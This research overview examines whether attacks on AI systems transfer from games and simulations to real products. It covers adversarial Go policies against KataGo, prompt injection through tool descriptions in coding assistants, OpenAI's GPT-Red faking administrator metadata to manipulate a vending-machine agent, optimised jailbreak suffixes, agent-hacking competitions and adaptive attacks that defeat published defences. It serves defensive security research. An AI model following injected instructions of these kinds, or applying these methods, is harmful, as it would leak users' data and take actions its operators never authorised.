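In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search that looks ahead. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", and more visits usually mean stronger play. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

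Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its move in any position. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

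The researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network badly misjudges whether the ring is safe, and typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

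This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. Searching deeper helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

The researchers also ran the attacker, unchanged, against two other strong Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Someone who saw only those figures might have concluded that both programs were nearly safe.

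Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacking program's recorded games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Pelrine also used the attack to beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo and two more programs. The attacking program itself did poorly against other Go programs because it chose moves as if its opponent were KataGo, but a person could adapt the attack to each opponent.

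### How long the repairs lasted

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began having it play a small share of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win any of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

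In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

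Each time, the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This is an adaptive attack, meaning the attacker revises it in response to how the target and its defences behave. The table gives results at 65,536 visits per move. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Games won by the new attacker |
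|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with practice on cyclic positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such practice | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

All of the defences failed against an attacker that could keep training, but the attackers had different amounts of training, so these figures don't show which defence is best. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which would needlessly give away two stones. An attack that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it was less effective against deeper search.

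The defences increased the compute needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that used less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of games at 512 visits, but never more than 4% at 4,096.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests why the repairs don't last. KataGo learns by playing itself, and rings of this kind rarely come up in those games. The rings also vary enormously in size, in how solidly their stones connect and in what sits inside them. Practising against one attacker therefore teaches KataGo to handle only the few variations that attacker used, and the next attacker finds others.

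The later paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network and cut the cyclic attacker's success from 70.44% to 23.91% over 720 games. The games began from positions where a ring had already formed, which favoured the attacker. The result is still weaker than it looks, because the attacker had never trained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against.

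KataGo itself switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026. Its public ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure whether the new networks can resist an attacker trained to beat them. The vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume they can.

### Why the Go attack carried over

The researchers who attacked KataGo were attacking a finished program. Bots on Go servers run the same kind of network and search that the attacker trained against, and an attacker there can still only place stones or pass, as in the laboratory. The sign researchers had mostly tested networks that read one frame at a time. Their laboratory tests left out the memory and the rules about when to display a sign that carmakers had added.

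The attackers' access to their targets differed as well. The Go attacker trained against KataGo itself, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues had to design their stickers on substitutes for the cars' systems. Against programs it had not trained on, the Go attacker succeeded about as rarely as the stickers did against the cars. The missing components may therefore explain less of the difference between the two cases than they seem to.

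Pelrine's games against Leela Zero show that such a low rate proves little about what an attacker who can adapt could achieve. Someone who bought one of the four cars could try one sticker after another until the dashboard no longer showed the stop sign, which nobody in the rooftop study tried.

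## Do attacks devised in games and simulations work on real products?

Three teams have developed attacks on language models in a game or simulation and then tried them on real products, and all three got some attacks to work. The first team ran a handful of demonstrations on chatbots in 2023. In 2025, another team measured success rates on both simulated and real coding assistants, and in 2026 OpenAI used a simulation to prepare an attack on a working vending machine.

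### From the password game to chatbots

Toyer and colleagues set up their password game as a bank. A successful attacker stole part of the defender's money, and a defender who resisted an attack earned a little. The game accepted a defence only if the model still granted access to someone who typed the right code, so players couldn't protect their money by making the model refuse everyone. Real products face the same constraint, since an email assistant that ignores all email is useless.

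The players all attacked a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Toyer and colleagues identified 16 strategies among 3,912 successful attacks. Players often simply asked for the instructions or the winning words. Some pretended that the defender's instructions had been a mistake, and others asked the model to start with its usual refusal and then keep talking. One popular attack cast the model as a sentient door with a new access code. Other attacks relied on quirks of the model, such as its odd behaviour after long runs of repeated characters. Players could read the attacks that had beaten them, so successful attacks spread quickly.

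The researchers needed a different goal to test these attacks outside the game, because commercial chatbots have no access code to steal. They chose to request jokes about Kim Jong Un, which ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard typically declined to tell. They adapted three attacks from the game and tried each with ten wordings of the request. As a control, they also put the request after an irrelevant passage from a bicycle review. One attack reliably got a joke from all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than the control.

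To get more serious results, the researchers had to combine text from the game with attacks they had written by hand. Bing Chat and Notion AI, a writing tool, then gave instructions for building a bomb.

These demonstrations show that an attack from a game can work on a product, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens. The game produced nearly 70,000 different attacks. The researchers chose these three because each had already shown promise on one wording, and three picked at random might all have failed.

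The tests also used a different kind of attack from the game. Players of the game overrode instructions that another player had written, whereas the chatbots refused to tell the jokes because of their training. (Getting round that training is usually called jailbreaking.) Toyer and colleagues also looked for products on which to try the original kind of attack, but they could usually override a product's instructions with little effort, so they didn't need the players' cleverer tricks. In this respect the game was harder to beat than the products were in 2023, probably because its players wrote their instructions specifically to keep attackers out.

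### Five coding assistants and their copies

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attacks in simulation and on real products, and reported a success rate for each. The attacks targeted coding assistants, which are agents that write, edit and run code on a programmer's computer. Users can connect these assistants to outside tools, and the harness puts each tool's written description into the model's input. Whoever publishes a tool controls its description. The researchers wanted a description that would make the assistant run an attacker's command no matter what the user had asked for.

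The researchers chose five assistants: Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf. These products run in graphical windows, which makes it hard to test them automatically thousands of times, so the researchers built simulated copies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the products' internal prompts (the hidden instructions and tool definitions that the harness gives the model), which had leaked earlier. The copies never ran any tools. The researchers only checked whether the model's first reply would have carried out the malicious command.

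An automated search then improved the attack. One language model read the assistant's internal prompt and wrote candidate descriptions in a matching style. The simulated assistant received each candidate along with a few ordinary user requests, and another model scored its replies from 0 to 100. The best candidate and the assistant's replies went into the next round, so that the writing model could distinguish between a description the assistant had ignored and one it had refused to obey. The writing model didn't see the users' requests, so it couldn't tailor the attack to them.

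The researchers tested the results on 100 cases per assistant, combining ten commands with ten user requests each. The average success rate was 70% when the search had used two training requests, 82% with four and 87% with eight. For comparison, they adapted a handcrafted attack that Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. It succeeded 50% of the time. They then ran the handcrafted attack and the best automated one on the real products:

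| Assistant | Automated, simulated | Automated, real | Handcrafted, simulated | Handcrafted, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 92% | 63% | 38% | 3% |
| Copilot | 85% | 41% | 78% | 1% |
| Trae | 89% | 72% | 78% | 3% |
| Cline and Windsurf, averaged | 84% | 38% | 28% | 2% |
| All five | 87% | 50.4% | 50% | 2% |

The automated attack still worked about half the time, which is alarming for an attack that runs commands on someone's computer. But no single percentage reduction in the simulated success rates would have predicted both results. Halving the simulated rates gives roughly the right rate for the automated attack but overstates the handcrafted attack's rate more than tenfold.

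Trae is the most striking case. In simulation, the two attacks succeeded 89% and 78% of the time. On the real product, one succeeded 72% of the time and the other 3%. A tester with only the simulated results would have considered both attacks serious and could not have known that one rarely worked on the real product.

Xie, Liu and colleagues attribute the general decline to defences inside the products and to unspecified differences between simulation and reality. They also note that they confined the handcrafted attack to the tool's description, although a stronger version also uses the tool's output. This limit can't explain the fall from 50% to 2%, because it also applied in simulation.

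The 2% figure may also be specific to the set-up. Xie, Luo and colleagues, largely the same team, tried a similar description-only attack on earlier releases of six real assistants, using various models. It succeeded in about 10% of attempts overall, but in nine out of ten attempts on Windsurf with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They also tried attacks from three published benchmarks on more recent releases of five of the products, and the attacks almost never worked. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, normally put their attacks in a tool's output, but the researchers had moved them into the tool's description, where a model is less likely to treat text as instructions. The failure of the third, MCPTox, is stronger evidence that benchmark attacks don't carry over to these products, because it was built around tool descriptions.

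### What the attacker had to know

The automated search relied on the assistants' internal prompts, so Xie, Liu and colleagues repeated it with less information, using two training requests and testing only in simulation. In the partial-information condition, they gave the search related prompts available to anyone online, much as a real attacker might find an out-of-date version of an assistant's internal prompt.

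| Simulated assistant | Exact prompt | Partial prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 93% | 80% | 6% |
| Copilot | 70% | 85% | 34% |
| Cline | 71% | 79% | 61% |
| Trae | 73% | 76% | 1% |
| Windsurf | 43% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 20% |

An approximate copy of the prompt worked as well as the exact one; it scored one point higher, but that difference is surely noise. So a company gains little by changing a few lines of its prompt after it leaks. Keeping the prompt secret would have stopped most of these attacks on Cursor, Trae and Windsurf, but not on Cline, where the search succeeded 61% of the time without access to the prompt.

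Changing the model lowered the average success rate more than moving from the simulation to the real products, which reduced it from 87% to 50.4%. The researchers took the descriptions they had developed against Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on the same simulated assistants with other models. The average success rate fell from 87% to 26%. It was 40% with GPT-5, 21% with Grok 4 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

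The effect of switching models differed between assistants. The attack on Cline worked 95% of the time with both Claude and GPT-5, but the success rate of the attack on Copilot fell from 85% with Claude to almost zero with all three new models. Xie, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way Copilot's prompt puts all the tool descriptions on a single line. They think that the attack had come to depend on how Claude processed that line, and that other models processed it differently.

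### An attacker trained by self-play

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Sam Toyer, one of the paper's lead authors, also led the work on the password game. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, to find attacks on its web-browsing agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). It took this approach much further with GPT-Red, using about as much computing power as it had used on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent commercial models.

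The training method is called self-play because the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. A round starts with a defender model doing an ordinary task, such as searching the web. The software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker tests drafts of the text on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version. The software then inserts that version and lets the defender continue.

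The attacker earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

The attacker often settled into one narrow style when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Training it against many defenders helped. In one experiment, the researchers trained an early version against nine models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not carry over well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses. Such an attacker could be dangerous to a new product even if all its earlier attacks failed there.

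OpenAI restricted the attacker to keep its attacks realistic. The attacker could change only one tool's reply or a few unprotected files, and it could not change files containing users' standing instructions to the agent. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules.

In other ways the attacker had a considerable advantage over a stranger sending a malicious email. It usually had access to the user's latest message and could test drafts on the defender. It often also had the defender's probability for each piece of its reply, which showed when a failed attack had nearly worked.

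### The vending machine in OpenAI's office

OpenAI then pitted GPT-Red against Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Vendy chatted with customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered products. Andon Labs, which built Vendy, had earlier worked with Anthropic on *Project Vend*, a similar experiment in which Claude managed a small shop.

GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated Vendy to practise on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the work, the simulation closely mirrored the real deployment, and GPT-Red could watch the simulated agent's tool calls. It had three goals:

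- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
- get Vendy to order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancel another customer's order.

After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Its attack included fake metadata (information about the message itself) that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

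This is the clearest example so far of an attack developed in a simulation causing the intended harm in a working product. But it involved only one target, whose operators had agreed to the test and whose simulation was unusually faithful. Achieving three goals out of three on one machine doesn't give us a success rate for agents in general, particularly if the same trick accounts for all three. Wallace and colleagues also don't report a run without the simulation, so we can't tell how much the practice helped or whether GPT-Red might have fooled Vendy on its first attempt without it.

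A further test used the real software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in ten invented scenarios where the attacker had to steal data. It therefore falls between a simulation and an attack on a product in use. GPT-Red and an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the new model became much harder to attack. One of GPT-Red's most effective methods was to write text that looked like the defending model's own reasoning, which the model then acted on. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model.

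Wallace and colleagues left some kinds of task and the strongest attacks out of the model's training. The model did less well on these, resisting from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

They also tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants, but fewer than 4% of its attempts worked on GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues note that even this figure overstates how often real attackers would succeed, because the test left out system-level protections. For example, a product might ask the user to approve a payment that the model has been tricked into making.

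The figure may also be too low. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The fixes to KataGo worked only until researchers trained a new attacker against them. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 during the test, so the test was tougher than a replay of old attacks. But OpenAI hasn't reported what happens when GPT-Red trains further against GPT-5.6, or whether the administrator trick would still work if Vendy ran on GPT-5.6.

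### What the successful attacks had in common

In both later studies, the attackers practised on a close copy of their target, but Toyer and colleagues had no such copy. Two of their three adapted attacks failed, and they had to rework other attacks by hand for the serious cases.

A copy can also be too crude to predict how the real system will respond. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), researchers attacked a language model that reads computer security logs, and compared its responses with those of a simple program meant to imitate it. The program predicted that bluntly telling the model to override its instructions would work 92% of the time, but it never worked on the real model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers had based the program on older attacks, which newer models have learned to resist. *GitInject* (2026) gives examples of attacks that a simulation can miss because they depend on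 details of a live machine.

The attackers also got feedback as they worked. When the attacks moved from simulation to real coding assistants, the automated attack kept more than half of its success rate, while the handcrafted one lost nearly all of its own. This is surprising, because an attack tuned to a simulation could exploit flaws that only the simulation has. The tuned attack was fragile when the model changed, though, so feedback seems to help most when it comes from the model the attack will target.

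OpenAI's experiments support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human contestants when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. In another experiment, with a different attacker, revising one attack after each reply worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

Finally, the attacks exploited the way a system decides whom to trust. The coding assistants put a stranger's tool description among their own instructions. Vendy accepted the sender named in a message as the real one. These are the same sort of mistake as the mislabelled group chats that Zhao and colleagues found, and an attacker can exploit them without a strange string of characters that works on only one model.

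Xie, Luo and colleagues have some good evidence that this weakness matters, because two of the products they attacked later changed how they handle tool descriptions. Their attack uses a tool's description to get the assistant to call the tool, then puts the malicious instructions in the tool's reply. On an older release of Cursor running Claude Sonnet 4, it worked in all ten attempts. The newer release shows the model only the names of tools at first, and with the same model the attack worked in one attempt out of ten. Cline made no comparable change, and the attack still worked on its newer release in nine attempts out of ten. Ten attempts is a small number, and the newer Cursor probably differs in other ways, but the gap between the two Cursor releases is too large to be due to chance.

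Real attackers can often get the first two advantages. Anyone can install Cursor or Cline, and Xie, Luo and colleagues point out that the hidden instructions are the same on the attacker's computer as on the victim's. An attacker can therefore practise on the product itself and doesn't need a simulation. A company's private assistant is harder to practise on because outsiders can't install or question it. Someone attacking Vendy without OpenAI's simulation would have had to test their attacks on the real machine, where its operators might have noticed the failed attempts.

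## Do attacks that beat one model beat others, including later versions?

Companies often replace the model inside a product, so nobody may have tried last year's attack on the model that customers use today. In the tests on simulated coding assistants, switching models cut the attacks' average success rate from 87% to 26%. Other researchers have taken thousands of attacks that beat one model and tried them on others, and the results depended heavily on which model the attack beat first.

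### Optimised suffixes

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks on small models that anyone can download, then tried them on commercial chatbots. Each attack adds a string of mostly meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. The string is chosen to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", because a model that has started to comply will probably continue.

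A program finds the string by repeated substitution. It starts with about 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It uses the model's internal calculations to list promising replacements for each token, tests 512 of them, keeps the best and repeats this 500 times. To get a suffix that works widely, the researchers optimised it on 25 harmful requests and up to four models at once. They then tested it on 388 requests:

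| Target | No attack | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5, perhaps because one of the small models, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's answers. They almost never worked on Claude 2.

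Optimising the suffix for longer didn't always improve transfer. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then fell, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the small models.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 had still refused, and got nearly all of them to work. Claude 2 also complied with at least one harmful request after a word game that replaced the key terms with other words.

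### The same method against agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts the method to indirect injection. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, banking, travel booking and Slack. The attack puts 15 optimised tokens on each side of a malicious instruction and plants the text where the agent will read it. It counts as a success only if the agent takes the harmful action in the simulated environment.

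The researchers optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They picked 20 combinations of user task and malicious task on which the attack had worked, then ran the same text on seven other models:

| Model | Text optimised for one task | Text optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
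| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks were between a third and three quarters as successful on other Qwen models, even one almost 60 times larger, but they nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family.

These figures don't prove that suffixes transfer less well than they did in 2023, because getting an agent to call the right tool with the right details is harder than getting a chatbot to start an answer. Hofer and colleagues also optimised on only one model, and they note that using several might have helped.

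GPT-5 was also less safe than the table suggests. When the researchers attacked it directly, with an automated search like the one that Xie, Liu and colleagues ran on coding assistants, about 5% of the attacks worked. Over four independent runs, the version of the attack designed for many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 task combinations. Testing GPT-5 only with the text from Qwen would have missed nearly all of these successes.

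The successful attacks on GPT-5 also used different tactics. Blunt commands that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue with the user's task. Attacks worked better on GPT-5 when the text seemed to belong to the task, such as false payment details inside a bill it was asked to read.

### Two public competitions

People can write attacks that transfer to other models better than optimised tokens do. The best evidence comes from two competitions, one described by Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and the other by Dziemian and colleagues.

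| | Earlier competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Kind of attack | direct and indirect | indirect only |
| Attack had to stay hidden from the user | no | yes, in most scenarios |

The earlier competition ran for a month in spring 2025. Contestants attacked agents that had simulated tools, trying for instance to make an agent acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Every model failed repeatedly, and contestants produced every kind of harmful behaviour they were asked for. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

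Some of these successes were not genuine. One contestant, who had to make an agent write French, got it to repeat "week-end", a French word, 100 times. Tricks like this can make attacks seem to transfer more often than they do, because almost any model that follows instructions will repeat a word, and the same judge may wrongly count it as a success each time. Zou, Lin and colleagues used a stricter judge when they later selected attacks for a benchmark.

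In the later competition, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The concealment rules, which the model's visible answer had to meet for an attack to count, widened this gap. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the rules in about 53% of those. Opus took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, and its answer met the rules in 24% of those. Without the rules, Gemini would have looked about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, instead of 17 times.

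Neither competition showed that a model's general ability was a good guide to its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. A company can't assume that a more capable model will stop the attacks that beat its old one.

### Why attacks on strong models carry over better

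Zou, Lin and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten the more resistant models tended to work on many others. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues then measured the first pattern in more detail. They selected up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 competition models and two others. (They left out the attacks that needed images when a model couldn't read them.)

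Only 44 of the selected attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers reran those 44 on each of the other models, between 44% and 81% worked, or roughly 19 to 36 attacks. These percentages come from a small set of attacks already known to work on Opus, so they don't directly measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Attacks rarely carried over in the other direction. Of the 276 selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, 0% worked on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

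Some of this asymmetry arises because more attacks beat weak models than strong ones. Suppose 500 attacks beat a weak model, 25 beat a strong one, and 20 beat both. Then 80% of the attacks that beat the strong model also beat the weak one (20 of 25), but only 4% of the attacks that beat the weak model also beat the strong one (20 of 500).

Each transfer rate is more informative when compared with the target's ordinary success rate. No more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model in the competition, so transfer rates of 44% to 81% mean that an attack that had beaten Opus was much more dangerous to other models than a typical attempt. But at Opus's ordinary rate of 0.5%, we would expect one or two of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen to work on Opus anyway. Beating Qwen was therefore no visible sign that an attack would do better than average against Opus.

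Differences in scenarios may explain part of the increase. Contestants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and those 13 may have been easy to attack on any model. Many of the Qwen attacks came from scenarios in which nobody had beaten Opus. Transfer may also have looked more common because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge.

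Chance matters too, because an attack that works once may fail the next time on the same model. When the researchers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally beaten, the success rate was at least 50%, but many failed. So the attacks that beat Opus worked on other models about as reliably as many attacks work when repeated on their original target.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work only on weak models. The attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed against GPT-5 fit this explanation, since they worked by looking like part of the user's task.

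Good disguise can't be the only reason that attacks carry over, because two tactics that worked on several models don't need to look like part of the user's task. The most successful tactic in the later competition imitated the model's own reasoning, and it was among the best against GPT, Claude and the open models. Another attack told the model that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. With only small changes in wording, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

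### What happens when a new version arrives

Some attacks also work on models that the attackers never tried. Zou, Lin and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in their competition. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios when given ten. They also found little or no relationship between a model's release date and its resistance to attack.

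Results from the later competition are more encouraging. The selected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because 344 of the attacks were chosen for having beaten it. Even if all 344 had worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it about 37% of the time, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

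A newer version might resist old attacks because it has become better at telling whose instructions to follow, or because its developer trained it on similar attacks. Testing it on a fixed collection of attacks can't show which explanation is right. GPT-5.6's strong result on the competition scenarios is similarly ambiguous because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

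*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests that used fixed collections of old attacks. The researchers revised their attacks in response to each defence and got success rates above 90% against most of them.

One of their methods was an automated search, in which a language model kept rewriting its attacks after seeing the results, with up to 800 attempts in each AgentDojo scenario. The table compares it with a standard attack supplied with the benchmark, on models without any outside defence:

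| Model | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The search's success rate counts a scenario as beaten if any attempt worked, while the standard attack's rate is based on one fixed template. In the last row, the search found a working attack against GPT-5 Mini in three quarters of the scenarios, often within a few dozen attempts, even though the standard attack had a 0% success rate. This doesn't mean that 75% of malicious emails would fool the model.

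MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist prompt injection, shows how a fixed test can exaggerate an improvement. The training cut the standard attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but cut the adaptive search's rate only from 100% to 96%. Its main effect on the adaptive search was to raise the median number of attempts needed from 14 to 37. Needing more attempts could still help protect a product that blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages, but it would do little against an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the model.

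Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. Without any information about the defence, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on Llama. When the researchers described MELON to the attacker, it added an instruction to ignore the malicious part when summarising, and success rose to 95%.

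Old collections of attacks also become less useful as tests, because developers can train models and detectors on published attacks. A low success rate may show only that the product recognises familiar text, and an attacker can write something new. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks which beat the detectors often looked harmless out of context, so a detector could catch them only by also blocking more legitimate text.

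The researchers gave their attackers generous conditions, including large amounts of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, the detector's confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how many resources an attack would need. They left out defences that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore a warning about defences that rely on trained models, prompts or detectors, and don't show that every design will fail.

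Even the automated search missed attacks that people found. In 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. Having many contestants helped, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%.

### Using a finding on last year's model

Suppose the company with the email assistant has a report of an attack that beat last year's model. It should start by running the original attack several times on the current product. If the attack still works half the time, a single test would miss it half the time, but five independent tests would all miss it only about 3% of the time. One success is enough to show that the product still has the weakness.

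If every attempt fails, the next step depends on how the attack worked. A meaningless string optimised on one small model will often stop working when the company switches to another developer's model. If the attack instead made a stranger's text look like the user's instructions, the company should rewrite it for the new model and harness and try again. Ten attempts would probably be too few, since the adaptive search needed 58 or more in half of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios it eventually beat.

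An attack that beat one of the most resistant models of its day is a good candidate for further work, especially if the new model comes from the same developer. An attack that beat only a weak model may well fail on a stronger one, but that failure is weak evidence about whether a different attack would work.

The company shouldn't assume the old success rate still applies in any of these cases. But it should keep the old attacks and rerun them whenever it changes the model, because a new model can be more vulnerable than the one it replaces.

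## How often does a simulated benchmark give the right verdict on a live system?

A company that reruns old attacks whenever it changes the model may want to use a simulator, a test environment that imitates tools and their replies instead of running the real ones. Simulated tests are quick and cheap, and they can't leak anyone's email. The alternative is live execution, or testing on the real platform, usually with a disposable account and dummy secrets.

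*GitInject* contains one of the few direct comparisons of simulated benchmarks with a live system. The researchers ran the same 69 attacks on three simulators and a live system. Fourteen attacks worked on the live system. The best simulator missed ten of them, and the other two missed all 14. The researchers had deliberately included attacks that a simulator would probably get wrong, so simulators would probably miss a smaller share of a more typical set.

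### An AI reviewer that reads strangers' code

Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose a change to a public project. The proposal, or pull request, contains the changed files and a written description. Some projects use an AI agent to review every pull request automatically. GitHub copies the proposed files onto a temporary machine, where the agent reads them and posts comments for the project's owners. In September 2026, a search of GitHub returned about 30,300 setup files that refer to Anthropic's reviewer, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

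The agent reads text from strangers, and it runs on a machine that holds credentials, such as an access token that lets it act on the project. Anyone with a GitHub account can attack it. They might try to make the agent publish the token or overlook a security flaw in code they submitted.

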